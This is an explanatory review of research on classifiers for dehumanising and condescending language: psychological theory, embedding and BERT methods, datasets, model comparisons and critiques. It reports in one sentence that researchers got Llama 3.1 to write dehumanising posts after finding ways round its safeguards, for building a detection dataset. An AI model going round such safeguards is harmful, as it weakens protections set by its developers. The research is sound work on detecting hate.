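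## Dehumanising language: from psychological theory to classifiers

Psychologists study dehumanisation because people feel weaker moral obligations towards anyone they regard as less than fully human. Comparisons with vermin were prominent in the genocides of Jews in Nazi Germany and of Tutsis in Rwanda. But dehumanising language can also be polite, so toxicity scores like Perspective's often miss it. To build classifiers that detect it, researchers first had to define "less than fully human", and many used the psychologist Nick Haslam's definition.

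### Haslam's dual model

Haslam's 2006 review distinguishes two ways of denying people's humanity. Animalistic dehumanisation denies a group the traits that separate humans from animals, such as reason, civility, morality and maturity. Mechanistic dehumanisation denies a group the traits that separate humans from machines, such as warmth, emotion, individuality and agency (the ability to make decisions and act on them). A speaker can deny a group one set of traits and still grant it the other, for example by describing its members as warm but uncivilised.

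Either kind can be explicit, with a direct comparison to an animal or a machine, or implicit, where the speaker only denies that the target has the trait. In *Beyond the Explicit*, Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues (2025) combine the two distinctions into four categories. The examples below are invented remarks about tourists.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Animalistic | "The tourists are back, grazing along the seafront." | "Tourists have no manners." |
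| Mechanistic | "Tourists are cash machines in sunhats." | "One coachload of tourists is the same as the next." |

Psychologists use the term "infrahumanisation" for a subtle, implicit form of dehumanisation in which people attribute simple emotions such as fear to another group, but not more complex ones such as remorse. People do this even without open conflict, and they do not necessarily dislike the group.

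Fact-checking the explicit examples would be pointless, because nobody thinks that tourists eat grass. The implicit examples are closer to real claims, and someone could in principle survey tourists' manners. But the result would not affect the label, because Assenmacher and colleagues told their annotators to highlight any text that portrays a group as rude, and did not ask them whether the group is rude.

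### Word associations in the New York Times

In *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, the first large computational study of the subject, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) examined how the New York Times wrote about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. They looked for four signs of dehumanisation: negative evaluation, denial of agency, moral disgust, and association with vermin.

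For the last two they used word vectors. A program reads a year of articles and represents each word as a list of numbers, adjusting the numbers until words that appear in similar surroundings have similar lists. Mendelsohn and colleagues averaged the vectors for "vermin", "rats", "cockroaches", "termites" and a few similar words to get a single vermin vector. They then calculated how closely the vector for "gay" pointed in the same direction, using cosine similarity:

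cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Suppose the vermin vector were (4, 3). A word at (3, 4) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a word at (4, −3) would have (16 − 9) ÷ 25 = 0.28. Real vectors have many more dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

This can reveal an association that no single sentence states. No Times writer in the collection directly compared gay people to vermin, and the three paragraphs that mention the comparison criticise it. A writer can still suggest it indirectly, for example by writing "scurry" instead of "hurry".

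Over the thirty years, "gay" moved away from both vermin and disgust. "Homosexual" got no further from vermin, and after 2000 it moved closer to disgust. By 2015 the words nearest to "gay" included "marriage", "couples" and "equality", while those nearest to "homosexual" included "pedophilia", "adultery" and "infanticide". Like a slur and its neutral counterpart, the two words can describe the same people. (Part of the late difference may come from the paper's own rules. By 2013 it was confining "homosexual" to references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, and to quotations and paraphrases.)

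The method has trouble telling dehumanisation from reports of it. On one measure of negativity, two of the most negative years for the word "gay" were 1999, after the murder of the student Matthew Shepard, and 2014, when the paper covered anti-gay laws and attitudes in Uganda and Russia. A newspaper that reports more attacks on gay people will therefore score as more hostile to them. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the most and least dehumanising paragraphs, the ratings supported the measures of disgust, vermin and negative evaluation, but not the one for agency. Ratings of the two sets of paragraphs differed most when workers judged the attitudes of people mentioned in the text and least when they judged the author's.

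Part of the study relied on a dictionary in which annotators had rated words from unpleasant (0) to pleasant (1). Some ratings reflected prejudice, with "heterosexual" rated 0.561, "gay" 0.388 and "homosexual" 0.333. The researchers removed such words before scoring paragraphs. They also acknowledged that representing people as strings of numbers is itself dehumanising.

### Women and men on an incel forum

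Baes, Raszewski and colleagues, including Haslam, applied an updated version of the method to a much more hostile setting in *A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse* (2026). They analysed 10.3 million posts from a forum for incels, or "involuntary celibates", men who blame women for their lack of romantic success. The forum is part of the "manosphere", a loose network of sites about men's grievances. The researchers replaced the vermin list with a general list of animals and added a measure of mind denial, which is low association with words for thinking and feeling.

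Women were dehumanised slightly more than men, though the gap was much smaller than one would expect. Across the four dehumanisation measures combined, the difference was about 0.19 standard deviations and was significant only on a one-sided test. No single measure showed a reliable difference, and the average association with animals was 0.31 for both sexes. There was no evidence that the gap changed between 2018 and 2024.

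This is partly because incels dehumanise men too, including themselves. An earlier study of metaphors on the forum, which Baes and colleagues cite, found that about 52% of the dehumanising metaphors targeted women, 27% incels and 21% other men. Baes and colleagues also point out that their measures were not designed to capture threats, newly coined insults or stories that justify violence, which other research finds fall disproportionately on women. Their averages are therefore good evidence about word associations but rather poor evidence about how the forum treats women overall.

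### Hiding the group's name

Word vectors average over every use of a word, so they can't be used to assess a single sentence. Card, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, scored sentences individually. They selected about 200,000 speeches on immigration from 17 million speeches in Congress. In each sentence that mentioned immigrants, they replaced the mention with a gap and used BERT, an early transformer, to estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary was to fill it. Higher probabilities for animal words mean that the sentence sounds more like one about animals.

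They did this for six metaphors: animals, vermin, disease, machines, cargo, and floods or tides. If *s* is the sentence with its gap and *W* is the list of words for one metaphor, the score is

*D(s)* = Σ *P(w | s)*, summed over every word *w* in *W*

and the overall dehumanisation score adds up the six results.

Take the sentence "The guards herded the ___ onto the train", and suppose the model gives "cattle" a probability of 0.11, "sheep" 0.07, "horses" 0.05 and "animals" 0.03. The animal score is

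0.11 + 0.07 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.26

With "helped" in place of "herded", the same four words might get 0.001, 0.001, 0.004 and 0.002, for a score of 0.008. (These probabilities are invented.) To compare two groups of speakers, Card and colleagues average the overall scores for each group and take the logarithm of the ratio. Averages of 0.012 and 0.010 would give ln(1.2), or about 0.18.

Because the method hides the group's name, the model can't penalise a sentence merely for mentioning Mexicans, as Perspective did with "I am a gay man" for mentioning gay people. But a sentence can sound as if it is about animals without demeaning anyone. "We must feed the ___" would presumably score fairly high. One of the study's own examples of a strong animal metaphor is a remark about "the herding of these" people into stockades, and the speaker may well have been protesting against their treatment.

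To check the scores, three of the researchers read a sample of sentences and judged whether an animal word could plausibly fill the gap in each. Their agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.59, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.73. This shows that the score measures how well animal words fit, but the check did not test whether the sentences in which they fit are dehumanising.

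The averages are more informative than single scores. Over the past two decades, Republicans used these implicit metaphors significantly more than Democrats. Mentions of Mexican immigrants in the same period scored slightly but significantly higher than mentions of Europeans, as did mentions of Chinese immigrants in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Overall, speeches about immigration have become much more favourable since the 1940s.

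Baes and colleagues used the same gap-filling technique to check that their models had learned the language of the incel forum. For "Women deserve to be ___", the ordinary BERT model ranked "happy" highest, with a probability of 0.13. After training on the forum's 2024 posts, the model ranked "raped" highest, at 0.56. This contrast is far starker than any in the study's averages, but it comes from only one sentence, and Baes and colleagues report no matching result for men.

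### Metaphors of immigration on Twitter

*When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) combines word associations with a prompted language model to study seven metaphors for immigrants: animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities and war. Several, such as water, fit awkwardly into Haslam's model, which covers likening people to animals or machines. But each metaphor suggests its own remedy. Calling immigrants a flood makes a stronger barrier seem sensible, and calling them vermin makes extermination seem sensible.

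Their score for a tweet has two parts. A language model first lists the metaphorical expressions, and the researchers divide the number of expressions for each metaphor by the natural logarithm of one more than the tweet's word count. A six-word tweet with one water metaphor gets 1 ÷ ln(7), or about 0.51. They then add the cosine similarity between the whole tweet and a set of short example sentences such as "they flood in", so a tweet can score for its overall meaning even if it contains no obvious metaphor.

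To test the score, Mendelsohn and Budak had about eight people judge each of 1,600 tweets. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.32, compared with 0.67 between two of the researchers. They therefore used the share of annotators who saw a metaphor as the right answer, rather than a majority vote. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. The best combination, with GPT-4 Turbo, had an AUC of 0.75 when a tweet counted as metaphorical if at least 30% of its annotators saw a metaphor. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen metaphorical tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen literal one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The AUC rose to 0.86 when the threshold was 80%, which means the program was better at finding the metaphors that most people notice.

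The wording of the prompt also mattered. A longer prompt with definitions helped GPT-4 Turbo on this test, but on its own, that prompt lowered Llama's score from 0.66 to 0.51, which is close to guessing.

Mendelsohn and Budak then scored 400,000 American tweets from 2018 and 2019. Conservatives used dehumanising metaphors more than liberals overall, though the gap varied by metaphor. The most left-wing liberals used more animal, vermin and parasite metaphors than moderate liberals did, possibly because people who object to migrants being treated like animals also use the word "animals". Tweets with these metaphors also got more retweets, especially when the writer was liberal.

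Researchers have not settled how much such metaphors change people's minds. In experiments that Mendelsohn and Budak review, animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration, and water metaphors increased support for a border wall. In another, animal and vermin metaphors raised support for privately run detention centres only among people already prejudiced against Latinos, and made Republicans more opposed to detention centres. Readers may notice an extreme metaphor and become suspicious of whoever uses it.

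### A dataset for all four categories

A trained classifier needs labelled examples, and until recently these were scarce and mostly limited to comparisons of people to animals. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier, 2024) introduced two collections of political text and film subtitles, a large one gathered automatically and a smaller one of about 900 examples labelled by people. Devavrat Joshi's Reddit dataset has 6,884 posts that dehumanise people by comparing them to animals, which he found by searching for 75 words used in such comparisons. Burovova and Romanyshyn labelled 4,111 sentences about Ukrainians from Russian social media. In larger hate speech datasets, dehumanisation is usually one label among several, with about 100 to 2,500 examples.

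Assenmacher and colleagues wanted examples of all four categories in English and German. Implicit dehumanisation is hard to search for because it has no distinctive vocabulary. They began with ten years of tweets and Reddit comments and kept the ones that named a group or used words such as "they" or "those". Then they searched these posts by meaning in three ways.

1. They turned questions from psychologists' surveys into templates, such as one describing a group as childish in its decisions, and looked for posts with similar sentence vectors.
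2. They looked for the nearest neighbours of dehumanising posts in existing English datasets.
3. They had Llama 3.1 invent dehumanising posts, after finding ways round its safeguards, and looked for real posts that resembled them.

This produced more than 490,000 candidates. The survey templates worked best for three of the four categories. For implicit animalistic dehumanisation, 75% of the posts found with the templates were dehumanising, compared with 54% of those found with Llama's output. Llama's output worked better for implicit mechanistic dehumanisation, where the rate was 65%, compared with 40% for the templates. Old datasets were the least productive source, with rates of 16% and 5% for the two explicit categories.

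The researchers chose 16,000 posts for annotation, 4,000 explicit and 4,000 implicit candidates in each language. Three crowd workers read each post, marked whether it was offensive, and highlighted the dehumanising words and their target. The researchers used the majority's answer. In English, the workers found dehumanisation in about 40% of the explicit candidates and 59% of the implicit ones. These percentages don't measure how common dehumanisation is on Twitter, because the researchers selected only posts they already suspected of containing it.

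Annotators agreed much more about some kinds of dehumanising language than others. For English, alpha was 0.58 for comparisons with animals but only 0.28 for comparisons with subhuman creatures such as monsters. It was 0.12 for portraying people as irrational and 0.10 for portraying them as interchangeable, so two people who read a post like the one about coachloads of tourists would agree only slightly more often than by chance. The researchers did no better on a test sample until they had discussed their disagreements. One cause was missing context, as in a post containing the phrase "they're actually maggots over there", which might be an insult to some people or refer to actual maggots.

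### How the 14 methods compared

Assenmacher and colleagues tested 14 methods on these posts. Some, including Perspective and language models given only the annotators' instructions, used no examples from the dataset. Others received 20 examples in the prompt. For the rest, the researchers fine-tuned a model by continuing its training on the labelled posts.

Adding 20 examples to the prompt consistently improved performance, by an average of 12%, and fine-tuning improved it further. Averaged over the four categories, the best F1 scores were 0.77 for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, 0.76 for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, 0.74 for HateBERT (an older and smaller model adapted to abusive language) and 0.73 for GPT-4.1 with examples in its prompt. GPT-4.1 was not fine-tuned because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning works. For a platform, the near-tie between the two Llama models probably matters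 more than the ranking, since the smaller one is much cheaper to run.

The categories differed in how well the methods did and in what went wrong.

| Category | Annotators' agreement (English) | Results | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit animalistic | 0.43 | Best category for most methods in English; the small Llama beat the large one | Flagging ambiguous phrases such as "the Chinese Virus" |
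| Explicit mechanistic | 0.38 | Held back by a shortage of examples, above all in German | Missing posts that treat women as sexual objects |
| Implicit animalistic | 0.29 | Among the largest gains from fine-tuning | Misjudging posts that repeat a stereotype in order to reject it |
| Implicit mechanistic | 0.29 | GPT-4.1's one good result without examples, an F1 of 0.72 | Misjudging remarks with several readings, such as one about people who "blend in" among Turks |

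Perspective and similar classifiers flagged a post that compared Indians to a virus, but missed one whose writer joked that his dogs were Republicans because they all barked whenever one barked for no reason. Fine-tuned language models could detect the joke as dehumanising. They had also learned that an animal word alone does not make a post dehumanising, and they did not flag a post about the sexes of earthworms.

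Fine-tuned models have an advantage in a test like this because they learn what these annotators counted as dehumanisation, while prompted models have to work from the instructions. The fine-tuned models' lead therefore reflects some mixture of skill at spotting dehumanisation and familiarity with the dataset's definition of it. What the models learned also carried over between languages, at least for explicit dehumanisation. A Llama model fine-tuned on English posts did about as well on German posts as one fine-tuned on German, and it did better on explicit mechanistic posts, probably because it had seen more examples.

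### Telling dehumanisation from other hate

A classifier that flagged every hateful post would catch most explicit dehumanisation without distinguishing it from other hate. Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Beyond Hate Speech*. They took 906 posts labelled as dehumanising from a public hate speech dataset. For an easier test, they mixed these with 906 posts of all kinds, just over half of them harmless. For a harder test, they mixed them with 906 posts labelled as other types of hate, mostly "derogation", meaning open insults and attacks on a group.

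They tried four language models with several prompts. The table shows each model's best accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Against posts of all kinds | Against other hate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7% | 68.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 67.4% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.3% | 50.3% |

These figures slightly overstate the models' performance because they come from whichever prompt worked best on the test itself. The F1 scores for dehumanisation are also less impressive than they look. Several are in the 60s out of 100, including GPT-4.1 mini's best of 64.0, but a program that called every post dehumanising would score 66.7 on a test where half the posts are dehumanising.

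The researchers also tried the four signs from the New York Times study as simple classifiers. Classifying text by its similarity to vermin words was correct about 54% of the time on the easier test, and requiring all four signs at once flagged almost nothing. The method is therefore nearly useless on a single post, although it can track a newspaper's language over thirty years.

Without examples in the prompt, Claude was 54.2% accurate on the harder test. The prompt with examples let it answer "blatant", "subtle" or "none", and its accuracy depended heavily on whether "subtle" counted as dehumanisation. The same answers were 78.4% accurate when only "blatant" counted and 53.9% accurate when "subtle" counted too. The published scores imply that Claude called about nine in ten of the other hateful posts at least subtly dehumanising.

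Those answers are mistakes according to the dataset's labels, but many of them might be correct under Haslam's model. A post that calls a group stupid or dishonest is derogation in this dataset and implicit animalistic dehumanisation in Assenmacher and colleagues' scheme. The two schemes can differ even on explicit cases, because the dataset's definition of derogation includes content that "demonizes" a group, whereas Assenmacher and colleagues count comparisons with monsters as dehumanising.

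Errors also varied by target group. Claude performed fairly evenly across groups, with slightly lower F1 scores for posts about women and trans people. The other three models' scores dropped sharply for posts about women, Muslims and trans people. Saffari and colleagues examined Claude and Mistral more closely and found more false alarms than misses for most groups. Mistral was especially likely to mislabel other hate as dehumanising when the target was gay men, Chinese people or trans people, and it often missed real dehumanisation of refugees and South Asians. Claude's misses were more frequent for lesbians and immigrants. A platform that used these models to punish dehumanisation more severely than other hate would therefore protect some groups better than others.

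The false alarms often involved violent or contemptuous language, such as a threat to beat someone up, or a loaded word like "illegals". The misses tended to be indirect, such as a riddle about whether a dog or a member of some group is smarter.

All the models in these two comparisons are at least a year and a half old, and today's are much stronger, so the scores don't show the best results now possible. The differences between groups may be more persistent. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) audited four newer models as hate speech classifiers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. It swapped the identities mentioned in sentences and found that the classifiers did not measure the same thing for every group. The audit covers hate speech in general, so it does not show whether newer models are better at distinguishing dehumanisation from other hate speech.

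### Harriet Over's objection

A better model would not help if the theory behind the labels were wrong. The psychologist Harriet Over criticised that theory in 2021 on two grounds. First, comparing people to animals need not dehumanise them. Parents call their children monkeys, and we say a brave person has the heart of a lion. Second, propaganda often credits its targets with human vices. A poster might accuse a minority of greed, treachery and secret plots. Rats can't plot or betray a loyalty, so whoever designed the poster seems to regard the minority as especially wicked human beings.

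If Over is right, much of what looks like dehumanisation could be ordinary hatred, with animal words used as insults. Some experimental evidence supports her view. Earlier research had found that people recommend harsher punishments for criminals to whom they attribute fewer human traits. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* describes six pre-registered studies that reproduced this result, then examined how desirable the traits were. The predictor of punishment was how bad people thought the criminals' character was. Most of the human traits in such studies are desirable, so a person who withholds them may simply be expressing dislike.

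*A Process Account of Dehumanization* defends research on dehumanisation but concedes a related problem. Adults attribute fewer traits involving complex thought to children than to other adults because of what children are like, and this does not imply that they regard children as less human.

The datasets address Over's first point fairly well. Assenmacher and colleagues cite her, and they told annotators to highlight only negative comparisons, not ones like "strong like a lion", and to ignore posts that quote a comparison in order to reject it. Joshi's method of searching for animal words addresses the point less well by itself, but his annotators rejected about a third of the posts it found.

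Over's second point is largely unanswered. Assenmacher and colleagues' scheme treats portraying a group as lacking morals as a form of implicit animalistic dehumanisation, and its instructions explain lacking morals as being dishonest, unscrupulous or prone to violate the moral code. These are the human vices Over had in mind. Animals have no morals either, so a defender of the scheme could justify the label for "they don't know right from wrong", but not for "they are liars", since a liar has to know the truth and mean to hide it. The dataset used by Saffari and colleagues is more consistent with Over's argument because it labels most accusations of vice as derogation, but it also leaves out most of what Haslam called dehumanisation.

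The four categories also may not be forms of the same thing. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children’s Evaluation* reports that psychologists' different measures of dehumanisation are at most moderately correlated, and some are not correlated at all. In one study it cites, Americans openly rated obese people as less human but did not deny them complex emotions. A classifier that detects animal comparisons well may therefore reveal little about whether a writer denies a group's feelings, and vice versa.

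Better psychology could settle some of this, which would change the labels. The annotators highlighted the words behind each judgement and recorded the category, so a researcher persuaded by Over could remove the posts about immorality and retrain the classifiers on the rest. The evidence for removing them would concern what dehumanisation is, not whether the people in the posts are actually dishonest, which is the only part a fact-checker could investigate.

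## Don't Patronize Me!: detecting condescension toward vulnerable groups

Condescending language often comes from people who want to help, such as fundraisers, volunteers and sympathetic journalists, whereas dehumanising language usually comes from people who dislike their targets. *Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) introduced the first labelled corpus of condescending language about vulnerable groups. A text can count as condescending in this corpus even if its writer meant well.

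### Ten keywords and two annotators

The researchers searched news stories published in 20 English-speaking countries from 2010 to 2018 for ten keywords: "disabled", "homeless", "hopeless", "immigrant", "in need", "migrant", "poor families", "refugee", "vulnerable" and "women". They took a similar number of paragraphs for each keyword and country, 10,637 in all.

Two annotators scored every paragraph 0 (not condescending), 1 (borderline) or 2 (clearly condescending). The sum of their scores is the paragraph's label, from 0 to 4. When one annotator chose 0 and the other chose 2, a third decided whether the label should be 1, 2 or 3, which kept 0 and 4 for paragraphs on which the first two fully agreed. The 995 paragraphs (9.4%) with a label of 2 or more count as condescending.

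The two annotators gave the same score to 86% of the paragraphs, but their kappa was only 0.41. Excluding paragraphs that either of them called borderline raises it to 0.61. In 590 cases, one annotator saw clear condescension and the other saw none. In her doctoral thesis, *Automatic Detection of Patronizing and Condescending Language Towards Vulnerable Communities*, Pérez-Almendros (2023) reports that both annotators saw clear condescension in only 39% of the paragraphs labeled condescending.

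The share of paragraphs that are condescending also varies by group. By the thesis's figures, about one in six paragraphs about homeless people or poor families is condescending, compared with fewer than one in thirty about immigrants. Journalists may pity homeless people more, or pity for homeless people may be easier to recognise.

### Seven kinds of condescension

The annotators then marked the condescending words in each of these paragraphs and sorted them into seven categories. The examples below are invented.

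| Category | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal power | Offers help from above, or grants people something that was never the writer's to give | "We should let deaf people have a say too." |
| Shallow solution | Presents a small charitable act as the cure for a deep problem | "Donate one old coat and lift a family out of poverty." |
| Presupposition | States an assumption or stereotype as fact, without a source | "The refugee children, who had never seen a book, were thrilled." |
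| Authority voice | Speaks for the group, or tells its members how to live | "Homeless people must first learn to forgive themselves." |
| Metaphor | Softens a hard situation with a figure of speech | "For migrants, life is a staircase with missing steps." |
| Compassion | Piles up flowery detail to make readers feel pity | "Her tiny hands clutched the last crust of a stolen childhood." |
| The poorer, the merrier | Admires people for their hardship | "They own nothing, yet their smiles are richer than ours." |

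Most of these have little to do with truth. One of the corpus's examples of unequal power is "They also have the right to love". Nobody would dispute the claim, but it is condescending because the writer seems to be conceding it.

Facts do matter when judging presupposition and shallow solutions. One example in the corpus describes disabled people as "simply unable to evacuate" because of physical limitations. A good study of evacuations might show that this description is fair, and under the researchers' definition, a writer who cited such a study would no longer be presupposing anything. Likewise, whether a donated coat is a shallow solution depends partly on what coats do for poor families. New evidence can therefore change a judgement of condescension in these two categories, as it can change a fact-checker's verdict, but it can't change the judgement of "They also have the right to love".

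### A charity appeal

Suppose a charity writes: "Just £5 from you will give these forgotten mothers the hope they need to get back on their feet."

"Just £5 from you" casts the reader as a rescuer and presents a small gift as a remedy, so it shows both unequal power and a shallow solution. "Forgotten" evokes pity without identifying who forgot the mothers. "The hope they need" presupposes that they lack hope, when they may need practical help such as childcare. "Get back on their feet" is a clichéd metaphor.

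Perspective would probably give this sentence low scores on all six of its scales, because it contains no insult, swearing, threat or attack on anyone's identity, and is unlikely to make anyone leave a discussion. A fact-checking system might check the £5 figure, but it would not assess the word "forgotten".

Measurements on real text support this. In *PclGPT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran Perspective on collections of hate speech and of condescending language, and the condescending texts scored much lower in both English and Chinese. In *ABLEIST* (2025), which studies prejudice against disabled people in hiring conversations written by language models, Perspective scored no conversation above 0.3, and the moderation tools from OpenAI and Microsoft also gave scores close to zero. *SDARE-Bench* (2026) tests language models on stigmatising scenarios that five harmful-content classifiers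 had all failed to flag.

A platform that wanted to find both toxic and condescending text would need two classifiers, or one with two separate outputs. Lowering Perspective's threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because Pérez-Almendros and her colleagues exclude openly offensive, aggressive or prejudiced messages from their definition of condescension. A text that should get a very high toxicity score therefore shouldn't count as condescending.

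The charity could ask for the same money by writing, "£5 pays for an hour of childcare, which is what most of the mothers asked us for." The mothers are no better off in this version, but it shows that they have their own views about what they need. Under the corpus's guidelines, a plain description of an extreme situation can also leave readers feeling sad and helpless without being condescending.

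### When kind words are the warning sign

Words of sympathy are evidence of condescension in this corpus, but might raise the writer's score on an empathy scale. A classifier can easily learn to associate words such as "us", "they", "must" and "help" with condescension, but it has more trouble learning when they are harmless.

In their first experiments, Pérez-Almendros and colleagues fine-tuned several models, and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, did best. It wrongly flagged as condescending a paragraph about "shocking failures" and "excruciating pressure" in Britain's health service. The paragraph used emotional language to attack the government but expressed no pity for anyone in particular. RoBERTa also missed a remark that the annotators considered condescending, which said that the people of a Pakistani province were resilient and that no face there showed hopelessness.

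Quotations cause further errors. One paragraph reports that a Philippine businessman challenged better-off families to "adopt poor families". The annotators labelled the paragraph condescending, though the idea was the businessman's and the journalist may have disliked it. Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, note that the corpus is often inconsistent about whether condescension inside a quotation counts.

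RoBERTa's F1 in those first experiments was 0.71, which overstates how well it would do on the full corpus. The researchers report that random guessing had a precision of 25%. A random guesser's precision equals the share of condescending paragraphs among those it judges, so about a quarter of the test paragraphs must have been condescending, compared with 9.4% of the corpus.

### The 2022 competition

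A tougher test came at SemEval, an annual competition in which research teams work on the same language problems. *SemEval-2022 Task 4* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2022) reports the results of 77 teams, which trained their systems on the corpus and then used them to judge about 3,800 new paragraphs. The organisers left out borderline paragraphs, which presumably made the task easier.

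| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa baseline | 39.4% | 65.3% | 0.491 |
| Winner (PALI-NLP) | 64.6% | 65.6% | 0.651 |

The winner found hardly any more condescension than the baseline, but it raised far fewer false alarms. For every 100 condescending paragraphs, both systems would find about 65, but the baseline would also wrongly flag about 100 other paragraphs, and the winner about 36.

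PALI-NLP combined the predictions of several RoBERTa models. It trained the layers of each model at different rates, because the layers capture different kinds of information about language. It also included condescending paragraphs in training more often than they occur in the data, so that the models could not do well by labeling every paragraph as not condescending. Forty-two of the 77 teams beat the baseline, and the runner-up finished 0.001 behind the winner.

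In a second contest, teams had to identify the categories of condescension present in each paragraph. The winner, BEIKE NLP, turned the question into a sentence with a gap and trained the model DeBERTa to fill it. Its F1, averaged over the seven categories, was 0.469, compared with 0.104 for the baseline.

| Category | Share of condescending paragraphs | Annotators' agreement | Winner's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
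| Unequal power | 73% | 58% | 0.66 |
| Compassion | 49% | 66% | 0.49 |
| Authority voice | 24% | 48% | 0.41 |
| Presupposition | 23% | 53% | 0.37 |
| Metaphor | 20% | 53% | 0.36 |
| Shallow solution | 19% | 57% | 0.53 |
| The poorer, the merrier | 4% | 67% | 0.47 |

No team scored above 0.44 on authority voice, presupposition or metaphor. Annotators also agreed least on these three, so some of the errors may come from the labels. People recognise "the poorer, the merrier" more reliably than any other category, yet six of the other nine teams in the top ten scored below 0.09 on it. The category is rare, so the models saw few examples, and getting a couple more paragraphs right or wrong can change a score a lot.

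Pérez-Almendros concludes in her thesis that the best systems come close to human performance at telling condescending paragraphs from others. She cautions, however, that the training and test paragraphs concern the same ten groups. Later experiments also persuaded her that the corpus mixes linguistic condescension, which lies in a writer's wording, with thematic condescension, which lies in the content. Models have more trouble with the thematic kind when the training data doesn't include the same themes. A system that does well on refugees and homeless people may therefore do worse on a group missing from its training data.

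### Newer models and the Chinese corpora

Prompted language models did badly at first. Wang, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 a definition of condescension but no examples, and tested them on paragraphs from the corpus. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.54 and Claude 3 had 0.52, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Their own model, PclGPT, a version of Llama 2 further trained on Reddit posts and labelled examples, had 0.81.

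These scores are averages over condescending and ordinary paragraphs, so they look better than the competition's, which cover only the condescending ones. One competition entry shows how large the difference can be. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2022), in *ML_LTU at SemEval-2022 Task 4*, report an F1 of 0.53 on condescending paragraphs and 0.95 on the others, which averages to 0.74. On data with the corpus's natural mix, a program that always answered "no" would average about 0.48, so GPT-4's 0.54 may be only slightly better than useless. (GPT-4 and Claude 3 are now several generations old.)

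Xiang and colleagues' results, from October 2026, did not improve on the competition's. They fine-tuned the original BERT and got an F1 of 0.528 on 1,046 paragraphs held back from the corpus, with a precision of 57% and a recall of 50%. When they tried to balance the data by adding nine copies of each condescending paragraph, each with a word deleted, the model flagged practically everything. Despite their paper's title, they report scores only for English. They describe a plan to repeat the work in Mandarin on CCPC, an existing corpus of posts from the social network Weibo and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, with labels for how strong the condescension is.

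Wang, Li and colleagues had already tested models on that corpus and on their own corpus of 18,253 posts from the same two sites. A Chinese version of PclGPT had the best F1 on both, again averaged over the two classes, with 0.60 on CCPC and 0.70 on their own corpus. GPT-4 scored 0.56 on each.

The Chinese corpora differ from the English one in more than language. Their texts are social media posts, so the writers mostly speak for themselves. In the newer corpus, a quarter of the posts are condescending, and the groups include children, the elderly and single parents, but not refugees or migrants. It also has a category for prejudice, whereas open prejudice would exclude a text from the English corpus. Two annotators might therefore disagree about a sneer at "so-called" poor families because they had trained on different corpora.

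Chinese researchers have also extended the work to video. *Towards Patronizing and Condescending Language in Chinese Videos* (2024) defines condescension as discriminatory, falsely sympathetic and hypocritical remarks about six groups. Under the English definition, a writer can be sincere and still condescending, and this is common. Including "falsely sympathetic" makes the label depend partly on whether speakers mean what they say, which is closer to detecting lies and hard to judge from a recording.

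In *CPCLDETECTOR*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) expanded the video dataset and added 103,000 viewer comments, arguing that a model may misunderstand a video without them. Their system, which uses the comments, outperformed earlier ones. The comments give a classifier some evidence of how viewers took a remark, though viewers can be condescending too.

### Asking the people concerned

None of these corpora shows whether members of a group would agree with the labels. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) asked 130 disabled people and 60 others to rate online comments from 1 to 10. Of the 200 comments, 175 were prejudiced against disabled people, nearly two-thirds of those only by implication.

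Disabled people rated the prejudiced comments 7.1 for toxicity on average, and other participants rated them 6.0. Perspective and two similar tools averaged about 4 or less on the same scale. Four language models came closer to the human ratings, at 5.3 to 6.9, but they tended to underrate kind-sounding comments. For example, disabled participants rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.7, while GPT-4 rated it 3.8.

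The question's wording explains part of this gap. When the researchers asked about prejudice against disabled people instead of toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rating rose from 6.5 to 8.2, while disabled people's average hardly changed. The model seems to have detected the prejudice without rating it as toxic. It also overrated the prejudice in a comment explaining that a certain word is a slur, giving it 6.6 when disabled participants gave it 1.3.

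Participants found many of the models' explanations generic, judgemental and sometimes condescending. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, got a more favourable result. They had disabled people annotate short stories about disabled characters, then asked more than 100 others to compare those annotations with GPT-4o's. Participants agreed with both equally but preferred GPT-4o's, which they found more consistent and easier to read.

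The instructions may have helped GPT-4o. Smith and colleagues told the human annotators to write in the objective tone of a spell checker and avoid personal anecdotes, but participants in the earlier study had wanted more warmth and personal experience. Even so, people valued the emotional depth of the human annotations.

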